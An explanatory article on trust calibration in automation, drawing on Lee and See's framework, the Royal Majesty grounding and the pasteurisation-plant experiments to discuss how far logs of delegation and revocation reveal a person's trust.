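# Trust calibration in automation after Lee and See, and how logs of delegation and revocation can be reviewed

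## What it means for trust to match a system

Trust calibration is the idea that a person's trust in an automated system should match what the system can do. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might affect how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with each other, and Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave the idea its standard form. It now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person and often need that person's permission to act. Software can record each permission the person gives or takes back. A reviewer might use this record to judge whether the person trusted the system too much or too little, though there appears to be no agreed method yet.

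One accident that Lee and See cite is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island late the next evening with 1,509 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Shortly after departure, the navigator set the autopilot to follow a programmed track and correct for wind and current using positions from the GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark, so it kept steering by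 the estimate. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west until it was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

The crew had several chances to notice the error. The receiver chirped for one second and then showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, away from the main console. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plots could not reveal its error. On the last watch the lookouts reported high red lights to port, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. He also told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not, because, he testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". At about 22:20 the ship veered without warning and he switched to manual steering. The ship grounded five minutes later, causing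 no injuries but costing about $7 million. According to the NTSB, the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, the whole voyage up to the grounding. Lee and See give the drift as 24 hours.

Lee and See contrast this case with that of operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit that the controllers could have brought. They cite Shoshana Zuboff, who observed the arrival of information technology in eight workplaces, three of them pulp mills, according to Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988). The mills lost good work that the controllers could have done, and accident investigators seldom examine that kind of loss.

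### The terms, in one example

Suppose Anna installs a program on her phone that pays her household bills from her bank account. It finds the amount and due date in each bill, decides when to pay and sends the money. The program is *automation*, which Lee and See define as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The definition also covers the ship's autopilot, the mill controllers and AI agents.

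Lee and See define *trust* as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent here is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. If Anna uses a program to read her bills, she cannot be sure it will read them correctly, and she loses money if it misreads one. If she were certain of the result or had nothing to lose, she would not need to trust the program.

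*Reliance* is behaviour, such as when Anna lets the program pay a bill or pays the amount it suggests. Earlier authors often failed to distinguish trust from reliance. Some defined trust as a willingness to become vulnerable, and others as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See separated trust from reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, Anna believes that the program read her last ten bills correctly. She feels that she can count on it, she intends to let it pay the next one, and she does so unless her phone is dead.

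*Capability* is what the program can do in given conditions; Lee and See also call it trustworthiness. Anna's program handles printed electricity bills well but the plumber's handwriting badly. *Reliability* is one measurable part of capability, the share of tasks of a stated kind that the program completes correctly. If Anna's program handles 97 of 100 printed bills correctly, its reliability on printed bills is 97%, but that figure doesn't apply to the plumber's handwritten ones.

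*Delegation* is a recorded decision to let the system act. Anna may approve one payment, hand over this month's bills as a single task, or give standing permission to pay every electricity bill under €100. *Revocation* is a recorded decision to take authority back. She might stop a payment partway through, override the program and enter the amount herself, or limit its permission to electricity bills. Both definitions require a recorded decision, so if Anna just stops checking the payments, she relies on the program more but hasn't delegated anything new.

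A *trust trajectory* is how her trust changes over time. She could rate her trust from 0 to 10 every month, or somebody could infer it from her behaviour. For example, she might approve actions one at a time in January, grant a standing permission in March, and revoke it in May after the program paid the same bill twice. Her ratings and the inferred trajectory may differ.

### Why more trust cannot be the goal

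The usual names for the two failures come from Parasuraman and Riley, who reviewed research on the human use of automation in 1997. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can result in poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they trace most often to false alarms. When faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones, even if the alarm is accurate. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds in 1% of the hours without a fault, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one and may soon switch the alarm off.

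Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. This can promote misuse and disuse by operators. Parts of the *Royal Majesty* case come close to abuse. The cruise line bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered, and the installer never connected the receiver's external alarm. The NTSB listed poor training and poor design in its finding of probable cause, along with the officers' "overreliance" and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told.

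*Automation bias* is the related tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and discount contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The officers who believed the electronic map over the lookouts showed this tendency.

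Lee and See connected misuse and disuse, which are behaviours, to trust, which is an attitude. Trust that exceeds the system's capability (overtrust) may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it (distrust) may lead to disuse. They use "calibration" to mean how closely trust matches capability. The possible outcomes of a single decision fit in a table with four cells.

| | The person relies on the system | The person does not rely on it |
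|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | The person gets the benefit | The person loses the benefit (the cost of disuse) |
| **The system is wrong** | The error does its harm (the cost of misuse) | The person escapes the error |

A general rise in trust makes people rely on a system more both when it is right and when it is wrong. They recover lost benefits but also let in errors, and whether they gain overall depends on the size of each. Suppose Anna has 100 bills and a program that would pay 90 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Paying a bill by hand takes €2 worth of her time and always succeeds. If a wrong payment costs €50 to sort out, relying on the program for everything costs her €500, while never relying on it costs €200. An advertisement that persuaded her to trust the program more would leave her worse off. If a wrong payment costs only €10, full reliance costs €100 and is better than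 paying every bill by hand. In both cases, she would do best to let the program pay the 90 bills it gets right and pay the other 10 herself, for €20. She benefits when her reliance rises and falls with the program's capability, which a campaign for more or less trust would not achieve.

The GPS on the *Royal Majesty* had served the ship well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded from this that they no longer needed a second source of position. Relying on the GPS worked while its antenna was connected. When the antenna cable parted, the officers kept relying on it in the same way, so their trust no longer matched the system and the ship ran onto a shoal.

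The table simplifies in two ways. Reliance is often a matter of degree, as Lee and See concede, since a person can use some of an automated system's modes and not others. The table's cells also classify outcomes, which are an imperfect guide to whether someone decided well. If a program gets 97 bills in 100 right, Anna does not misuse it each time it gets one of the other three wrong. Misuse means relying on the program when she should not have, given what she could have known. Operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them, as Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army.

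### Why the question turns on records

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They can ask people about it, but people may not act as their answers suggest. Lee and See cite 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to disuse the automated aids. Handing over control and taking it back are events that happen at a definite time, so a machine can log them. Operators in process plants were taking control back from automation long before software agents existed. Bainbridge (1983) described automatic control in which designers expect a human operator to take over in abnormal conditions. AI agents now generate many such events when they ask for a person's approval before acting.

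There is some evidence that delegation events carry information about trust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000), whose participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others believed the same controller was another operator. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to delegate among those who knew they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that people feel they bear final responsibility when their partner is a machine, but share it when their partner is a person. On this evidence, a log of delegation to automation is a better indicator of trust than a log of delegation between colleagues would be.

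A log of delegation and revocation still reveals little about trust when it contains few events. A log of who steered the *Royal Majesty* would show one delegation, soon after departure, and one revocation about five minutes before the grounding. Officers who verified the GPS every hour would have left the same two entries as officers who never did. The second officer took the wheel because the ship had lurched, without knowing that the GPS was at fault, so it would be a mistake to read the entries as unbroken confidence followed by sudden distrust. Logs can also contain wrong data. From early in the voyage, the ship's automatic bell log stored courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was heading about 336°. The NTSB could use that log to date the GPS failure only because investigators had other records to compare it with.

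An operator's decision to use or not use a system can have causes other than trust. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and still not use it because they lack the time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect the decision. Some people even accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves. In a log, that experiment can look like trust or distrust, depending on whether the operator switched the automation on or off.

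Fieldwork in offices shows that people may leave a system unused for reasons other than distrust, and may use one they do not trust. Zuboff's *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981) describes a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. Six months later, none of the twenty analysts had used it. The analyst she quotes did not complain of wrong answers but asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" Among managers and professionals, she also found worries about status, losing a secretary and work becoming easier to measure. A data analyst at another large bank had little or no trust in her system but used it every day because her job depended on it. She kept parallel records and repeated calculations by hand, yet the system's log would have shown her as a regular user. People can also rely on a system to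 avoid responsibility. One worker in Zuboff's later research, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, reasoned that the computer was responsible for the result if the worker did what it said.

Anna's revocation in May is ambiguous in the same way. She may have lost trust in the program after the double payment, or she may have changed banks that week. The log entry would be the same in either case, so a reviewer needs evidence from outside the log to tell which happened, such as a trust rating Anna gave at the time or a count of the program's errors.

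## 1987 to 1996: the first experiments on trust and taking back control

In experiments that began in the 1980s, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray collected operators' trust ratings and recorded when the operators took control. The operators ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and chose between automatic and manual control of its equipment.

### Muir's borrowed theory

In *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids* (1987), Muir proposed extending existing theories of trust between people to machines, and using the result to calibrate users' trust in decision aids, which are programs that recommend a choice to a person. Lee and See credit their definition of calibration to this paper and a later one by Lee and Moray.

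Muir combined two theories, as Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis that repeated Muir's later experiments. The first came from Bernard Barber, who described trust as a set of expectations. People expect the natural and social order to persist, they expect others to be competent in their roles, and they expect others to meet their responsibilities even when that means putting their own interests second. A patient, for example, expects a surgeon to operate well and to put the patient's interests first.

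The second theory, by Rempel and colleagues, described how trust grows in close relationships. At first, people judge whether a partner's behaviour is predictable. With more experience, they come to see the partner as a dependable person. Finally, they develop faith that the partner will care for them in situations neither has yet faced.

Muir applied these stages to machines. A pump is predictable if it always does the same thing in the same conditions. It is dependable if the operator can count on it as a whole. The operator has faith in it if they expect it to cope with conditions they have never seen it handle. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop in that order, so a new operator's trust would depend mostly on predictability and an experienced operator's mostly on faith.

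### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray tested this in two experiments, which they ran before the Lee and Moray study of 1992 but did not publish until 1996, in *Trust in automation. Part II*. In Jieun Lee's reprogrammed version of the task, a pump moved raw milk from a main vat through a heater to a valve. The valve sent milk between 70 and 85°C to the output vat, discarded hotter milk because it had burned, and returned cooler milk to the main vat. The operator adjusted the steam by hand but could choose automatic or manual control for the pump. The goal was to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, which would shut the plant down.

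The researchers gave the pump two kinds of fault. A control fault made the pump run 10% faster than requested or vary at random around the requested rate. A display fault made the operator's reading 10% too high or made it vary at random. Including the faultless settings, the control and the display had three settings each, which made nine combinations. In Jieun Lee's version of the experiment, each operator did four runs on each combination.

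After every run, the operators rated their overall trust in the pump and its display, as well as qualities such as competence, dependability and faith. They marked each rating on a 100-millimetre line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". The software recorded the share of milk pasteurised, the number of manual pump adjustments and the share of time the pump spent on automatic.

Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to an independent component of the same plant. Trust and use had a strong positive correlation. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored it more closely the less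 they trusted it.

The stages of trust did not appear in the order Muir had predicted. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. It makes some sense for faith to come first, since someone new to a machine has seen little of its behaviour. However, Jieun Lee did not find the same order in a replication with twelve male students, a larger group than the original. The analysis excluded three students who let the plant crash. Among the other nine, dependability was the best predictor at all four points Lee examined, explaining between 86% and 92% of the variation in overall trust. Faith explained between 26% and 69%. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, cited the failed replication as a reason to run further experiments on the same question.

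Neither ordering deserves much weight. Nine people are too few to separate three closely related qualities, and some of the questions nearly repeat each other. Operators rated dependability by how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by how far they trusted the pump, so the two ratings were very likely to go together. Jieun Lee's finding that responsibility predicted trust better than competence in eight of the nine conditions has the same problem, because operators rated one by whether the pump performed its function properly and the other by whether it performed the task it was designed for.

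In the replication, operators rated their trust at about 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it varied at random. Control faults had no reliable effect on overall trust, whereas Muir and Moray had found that both display and control faults affected it.

### How trust recovers after a fault

Lee and Moray (1992) used a similar plant to track trust from one trial to the next. The operator could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, operators completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26, and a second fault appeared on trial 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske,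 Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that one of these faults lasted for a single trial and the other for all the trials of a day.

Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed. The effect of a fault then lasted for several trials. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model, which is an equation that predicts a value partly from its own past. Dekarske and colleagues write it as follows, where *t* is the current trial and *t*−1 the one before:

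Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

The first term is the trust carried over from the previous trial, and φ₁ sets how much of it remains. In the two performance terms, A₁ is the weight of the plant's output on the current trial, and φ₂ is the relative weight of its output on the previous trial. The two fault terms work in the same way. They are separate from performance because a fault can reduce trust even if the operator keeps output up. The last term, a(t), is random error.

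An example with invented numbers shows why trust changes gradually. Suppose that on each trial an operator keeps 60% of her previous trust, a normal trial's output adds 3.2 points, and a fault subtracts 1.2 points. For simplicity, the example leaves out random error and the previous trial's output and faults. Without faults, her trust stays at 8, because 60% of 8 is 4.8 and adding 3.2 gives 8 again. The table shows her trust after one faulty trial and during a fault that continues.

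| Trial | Trust after a fault in trial 1 only | Trust with a fault in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 5.2 |

After the single fault, the pump works normally from trial 2 on, but the operator's trust is still below 8 in trial 5. Each rating includes part of the previous one, so trust recovers over several trials. When the fault continues, it takes off another 1.2 points in each trial, and trust sinks towards 5, where losses and gains balance.

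According to Jieun Lee, the real operators' trust began to recover while the fault was still present, though it did not return to its earlier level. The second column does not reproduce this partial recovery, but the full equation allows for it. If operators learned to work around the faulty pump, output would have improved and raised their trust through the performance terms, while the fault terms would have kept it below its starting level.

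The carry-over may partly come from people repeating their previous rating to be consistent, and the equation cannot separate that habit from lasting trust. Dekarske and colleagues also point out that the instructions told participants they would "assess the plant's performance" on four criteria, including trust. This may have encouraged participants to make their trust ratings follow output, and so exaggerated the link that the model describes.

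### Trust minus self-confidence

The 1992 equation predicts trust, but not whether operators will use manual or automatic control. In the same study, Lee and Moray suggested that operators choose by weighing their trust in the automatic controller against their confidence in running the system by hand. John Lee (1992) tested this in his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, with four experiments on the same kind of plant. He and Moray published the central result under the same title in 1994.

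They found that operators generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true. The difference between the two ratings is therefore what matters. An operator who rates trust at 4 and self-confidence at 2 will tend to leave the pump on automatic, while one who rates them at 7 and 9 will tend to run it by hand, despite trusting the automatic control more.

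Operators' choices also showed *inertia*, meaning their use of a controller depended partly on their earlier use of it. People tended to stay in their current mode after a small change in trust or self-confidence, perhaps because switching takes effort and an operator busy with the heater may not stop to reconsider the pump. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later modelled such choices as a sequence of linked decisions.

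This example uses invented ratings and a simplified rule. Ben runs a plant whose pump is on automatic. He switches modes only when he rates the other mode at least 2 points higher. The pump works equally well all week, and his trust in it stays at 7. In the evenings he practises manual control on a simulator.

| Day | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Pump mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
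| Monday | 7 | 4 | +3 | Automatic |
| Tuesday | 7 | 6 | +1 | Automatic |
| Wednesday | 7 | 8 | −1 | Automatic |
| Thursday | 7 | 9 | −2 | Manual |
| Friday | 7 | 8 | −1 | Manual |

The log would contain one event, Ben's takeover on Thursday. He took over because of practice that had begun days earlier, and his trust in the pump never changed. A reviewer who saw only the log might conclude that he had lost trust in the pump, or look for a fault that occurred that morning. Ben's ratings are the same on Wednesday and Friday, but inertia keeps the pump on automatic on Wednesday and on manual on Friday, because he started those days in different modes.

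An operator's trust can also fall without producing an entry in the log. If Ben's self-confidence had stayed at 4 and a fault had reduced his trust from 7 to 5, he would have left the pump on automatic.

Lee and Moray's statistical model combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's bias, a steady leaning towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. This is a close fit for human behaviour, but some of it comes from the operators' biases, and some from people's tendency to go on doing what they were doing before.

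Lee's third experiment gave similar results with different faults. It also showed that the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. An operator whose log records manual control half the time may therefore have lost trust in the system, or may always have preferred to do things by hand. A change from the operator's own usual pattern is better evidence of lost trust than a difference from a colleague's pattern.

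### Where switching and trust ratings differed

Jieun Lee's replication of Muir and Moray shows how far a switching record and trust ratings can diverge. Overall trust had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of time the pump spent on automatic, so it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in use (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Its correlation with the number of manual pump adjustments was stronger, at −0.48, but still left more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. These figures treat 324 runs by nine people as independent observations, so they are less precise than the number of runs suggests.

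The operators' behavior helps explain the low correlation. Three of the nine used only manual control and three used only automatic control, so their trust ratings could change from run to run while their choice of mode stayed the same. Lee states that the operators who always used automatic control gave significantly higher trust ratings than those who always used manual, but the reported p-values are above 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The choice of mode therefore revealed very little about these six operators' trust.

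Muir and Moray had found a much closer relationship between trust and use. Both results can hold if the relationship depends on the people and the task. Jieun Lee's operators spent more time on automatic than the original operators did, and Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s. Leaving a machine on automatic out of habit is weaker evidence of an operator's trust than making a fresh choice each time.

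How often operators check automation can reveal distrust that their switching between automatic and manual control does not. John Lee's fourth experiment examined the information operators used to control the plant, and found that they checked automation more often when they did not trust it, as Muir and Moray had also reported. A record of switching would miss this checking, as it would have on the *Royal Majesty*, but a log of which displays each operator opened could show it. Frequent checking is not always a sign of distrust, because a new operator may check a pump often just to learn how it works.

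The trust ratings are also limited because participants gave them at the end of a trial or run, so they could not capture how much an operator trusted the automation at the moment of switching. If an operator took over the pump halfway through and then saw it working normally again, their trust might have partly recovered by the time they rated it. Asking for a rating at every switch would fix the timing, but it would interrupt the work and might make operators think about trust when they otherwise would not.

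The stakes were also low. Lee and See's definition of trust requires some vulnerability, but an operator who ruined a batch in the simulator lost only part of a score, not real milk. People may be slower to hand over control, or quicker to take it back, when a mistake costs them money. The experiments therefore can't be used to calculate a real operator's level of trust from their switches between manual and automatic control. They do show what to ask when someone takes over: how much the person trusts the automation, and how confident they are of doing the job by hand.

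## 2004: Lee and See's account of appropriate trust

The plant experiments showed that trust influences people's use of automation but does not fully determine it. They did not provide a general account of how much trust is appropriate. Lee and See developed one by combining those experiments with research on trust in other relationships, such as those between romantic partners, managers and their staff, or firms.

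### From belief to behaviour

Some psychologists defined trust as an expectation, for example that other people will keep their word. The most widely used definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor that person. Ajzen and Fishbein described a chain in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Willingness is an intention in this chain. Lee and See placed trust one step earlier, as an attitude, and treated reliance as a behaviour.

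They did so because other influences enter at every link. The table lists the influences that Lee and See place at each step.

| Step | In Anna's case | What else acts at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | She thinks the program read her last ten bills correctly | Reputation, gossip, features of the interface |
| Attitude (trust) | She feels she can count on it | Her general readiness to trust, her organisation, her culture |
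| Intention | She means to let it pay the next bill | Workload, effort, perceived risk, self-confidence, curiosity about how the program behaves |
| Behaviour (reliance) | She lets it pay | Lack of time, mistakes in setting it up |

Trust also differs from belief, because trust is an attitude and includes a feeling about the facts. Two operators may believe that a pump fails once in 50 runs, but only one may feel comfortable letting it run unattended.

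Self-confidence can cause people to rely on automation less or more than its capability warrants, even when it performs as well as they do. Lee and See cite Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), whose participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that reproduced their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

A log of delegations covers only the last row of the table. To infer trust from the log, a reviewer has to rule out the influences in the last two rows.

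Some researchers still skip this step. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, reviewed how software engineering articles use the word "trust". Some articles treated a high acceptance rate for AI-generated code as trust, even though time pressure or the type of task can also lead developers to accept it. Baltes and colleagues point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI coding assistants and use them anyway.

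### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See explain appropriate trust with a diagram that plots trust on the vertical axis and the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. A diagonal line marks where the two match, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Trust is well *calibrated* when it falls near the line.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. This would appear on the diagram as a line much flatter than the diagonal.

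*Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. With high *functional specificity*, a person trusts each function or mode according to what it can do. With high *temporal specificity*, trust rises and falls with short-term changes in capability, including those caused by the situation.

The following four people use bill-paying programs like Anna's, and each fails on one measure. The numbers are invented. For simplicity, trust here means the number of bills out of 100 that a person expects the program to handle correctly.

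| Person | What the program gets right, out of 100 | What the person expects | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Handwritten 50, scanned 65, printed 80 | 65, 80, 95 | Calibration |
| Dan | Handwritten 50, scanned 65, printed 80 | 63, 65, 67 | Resolution |
| Elif | Amounts 95, due dates 55 | 75 for both | Functional specificity |
| Felix | 95 in the first three weeks of a month, 55 in the last | 85 all month | Temporal specificity |

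For each kind of bill, Clara expects 15 more to be correct than are. She knows which kinds are harder and by how much, so she only needs to lower each expectation by 15.

The program scores 30 points higher on printed bills than on handwritten ones, but Dan's expectations for the two differ by only 4 points, so he overtrusts it with handwriting and distrusts it with print. He would look well calibrated to anyone who checked only the averages, because his average expectation and the program's average score are both 65. He will probably treat all his bills alike, though he would do better to separate the handwritten ones from the printed ones.

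The two measures overlap in this example. Dan's calibration is good on average, but his expectation for handwritten bills is 13 points above the diagonal, which is poor calibration for that kind of bill. Lee and See give no formula for either measure, so anyone who reports calibration needs to state whether the figure is an average or applies to each kind of task.

Elif has tried three programs that scored 60, 75 and 90 overall, and she expected exactly those scores. She can tell a good program from a bad one, but she trusts each program as a whole. The program in the table scores 75 overall because it reads amounts well and due dates badly. Elif would do best to let it fill in the amounts and to enter the dates herself.

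Felix's bank rejects many payments in the last week of each month, when its computers are overloaded. His expectation of 85 is right for the month as a whole, since three weeks at 95 and one at 55 average 85, but in the last week he expects 30 too many successes.

One of the two parts of temporal specificity is how quickly trust responds to what the person has seen, which Lee and See link to the time-series equation from the plant experiments. Suppose the automation's capability changes once and then stays constant. An operator who carries over 60% of her previous trust on each trial will make more than half of the adjustment within two trials (0.6² = 0.36 of the gap remains), while one who carries over 90% will need seven trials (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

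The other part is adjusting trust to circumstances before anything goes wrong. Because he knows about the bank's computers, Felix could lower his trust on the 24th without waiting for a rejected payment. In a log, this would look like a revocation without a cause, because no error came before it.

A log can show the specificity of a person's trust only if the permissions are divided as finely as that trust. If Elif's program has a single on/off switch, her log will be the same whether or not she trusts the program differently with amounts and dates.

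### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust, using distinctions Lee and Moray made in 1992. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past reliability. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it as they intended. Anna might know that her program paid 97 of her last 100 bills correctly, that it looks for the amount next to the word "total", and that its makers intended it for household bills, not business invoices.

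Performance, process and purpose correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues found people look for in each other. Benevolence is the hardest to apply to automation, since a program has no intentions towards its user. Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially if it talks.

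This scheme could explain why faith predicted trust first and predictability last in Muir and Moray's results, the reverse of what Muir had expected. Lee and See argue that performance, process and purpose are levels of description, which people can learn about in any order. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw much of its behaviour, so they had grounds for faith before they had grounds for judging predictability. This explanation is plausible, but Lee and See proposed it after the result was known. A direct test would be to give one group the description and another group only practice, and compare the order in which their trust develops.

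People can also infer one kind of information from another. If Anna learns that the designers built her program for printed bills, she can guess that it will struggle with handwriting before she sees it make a mistake. Trust suffers when different kinds of information conflict, as when a manager's actions contradict their stated intentions. It also tends to be more fragile when it rests on only one kind. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a record of more than three years of good performance to rely on, but that record did not show how the autopilot would behave once the antenna was disconnected.

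People can keep trusting faulty automation if they understand the fault. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced operators' trust more than a large but constant error. An operator who knows that a pump always runs 10% too fast can set it lower, but can do little about a pump whose speed varies at random. Riley (1994) similarly found that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. A reviewer who sees someone continue to delegate after an error should therefore check whether they had found a way around it.

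### How information becomes trust

Two people with the same information may reach different levels of trust. Lee and See distinguish three processes by which people interpret what they know.

In the *analytic* process, people reason from evidence. Anna might estimate how often the program makes a mistake and how much each mistake would harm her. Lee and See think this gives a useful standard for how much trust is reasonable, but a poor description of how people form trust, since even experts seldom make such calculations.

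In the *analogical* process, people judge by category, rule or reputation. They trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Hearsay can also build trust. Frequent false alarms tend to make people respond more slowly to warnings, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) found that gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this effect.

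The *affective* process works through feelings. After computers arrived at one plant, Zuboff interviewed an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire. One of his remarks was about how he felt, not how often the new system was wrong: "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

Lee and See believe that affect influences reasoning more than reasoning influences affect. Part of their evidence comes from gambling experiments by Bechara and colleagues. Healthy participants showed a change in skin conductance, a physical sign of emotion, and began to avoid risky choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but chose badly. These experiments did not involve automation, so they are better evidence about decisions in general than about trust in machines.

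Yeh and Wickens (2001) provide more direct evidence that appearance affects trust. They found that more realistic images increased people's trust in a system that pointed out possible targets, and made them rely on it more. If a company redesigns the screen of its bill-paying program, users may delegate more to it the next day even though it reads bills as well as before. A reviewer would need the dates of such changes to explain the increase.

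### How distrust can lock itself in

Lee and See describe a closed loop in which trust affects whether people rely on automation, and reliance affects what they observe of it. A person who does not trust a system is unlikely to use it, and so may learn little about its capability and have no reason to trust it more.

The strength of this effect depends on the type of automation. A pilot who ignores a system that highlights possible targets can still see whether its highlights are correct, but an operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust did not fully recover in the plant experiments after the automation improved.

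In this invented example, Gina and Hugo have the same program, which gets 40 of every 100 bills right for four months and 90 after an update. Each of them uses it only in months that they begin with trust of at least 50. A month of use moves their trust one fifth of the way towards the program's actual score, and a month without use leaves it unchanged.

| End of month | Program's score | Gina's trust | Hugo's trust |
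|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 40 | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 40 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 48.2 | 59.8 |
| 6 | 90 | 48.2 | 65.9 |
| 7 | 90 | 48.2 | 70.7 |
| 8 | 90 | 48.2 | 74.6 |

Gina rightly stops using the program at the end of month 4, because it gets most of her bills wrong. From month 5 she would benefit from using it again, but she never sees the improvement, so her trust doesn't recover. Hugo learns at the same rate but started with more trust, so he takes longer to lose it and is still using the program when it improves.

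Gina's log would contain one revocation and no later entries, so it would not show that her decision, sensible at first, became disuse in month 5. To notice this, a reviewer would need to know that the program had changed, for example from the dates of its updates or from other users' results.

Unlike Gina, a real person might regain trust in the program after hearing from a colleague that it has improved, or after switching it on for a while to see what it does. Still, Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) found that when automation began with low reliability and then improved, the poor start continued to depress trust and reliance. Lee and See also think the loop helps explain why, after starting with slightly different levels of trust, some operators end up using only automatic control and others only manual control.

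Overtrust can also sustain itself, because people check highly trusted automation less often, so they may miss its faults and go on trusting it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people with several tasks were poor at noticing failures in reliable automation, whereas participants in an earlier study, whose only task was to monitor it, caught almost all of them. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with rare faults showed the same pattern. In another experiment, participants were substantially better at detecting failures after taking over the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes.

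However, a person can miss a failure without overtrusting the automation. Lee and See mention Moray's alternative explanation, that people may weigh the effort of checking against the chance of a fault. Suppose one of Anna's 100 bills contains an error that would cost her €10, and checking each bill takes €0.50 worth of her time. Checking them all would cost €50 to save €10, so checking none is a reasonable choice even if the wrong bill goes through.

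### Advice on design and training

Lee and See recommend that designers aim for appropriate trust and not for greater trust. Most of their advice, which they call tentative, concerns what to show people:

- the automation's past performance, and how it varied with the situation;
- its intermediate results, in a form that operators can understand;
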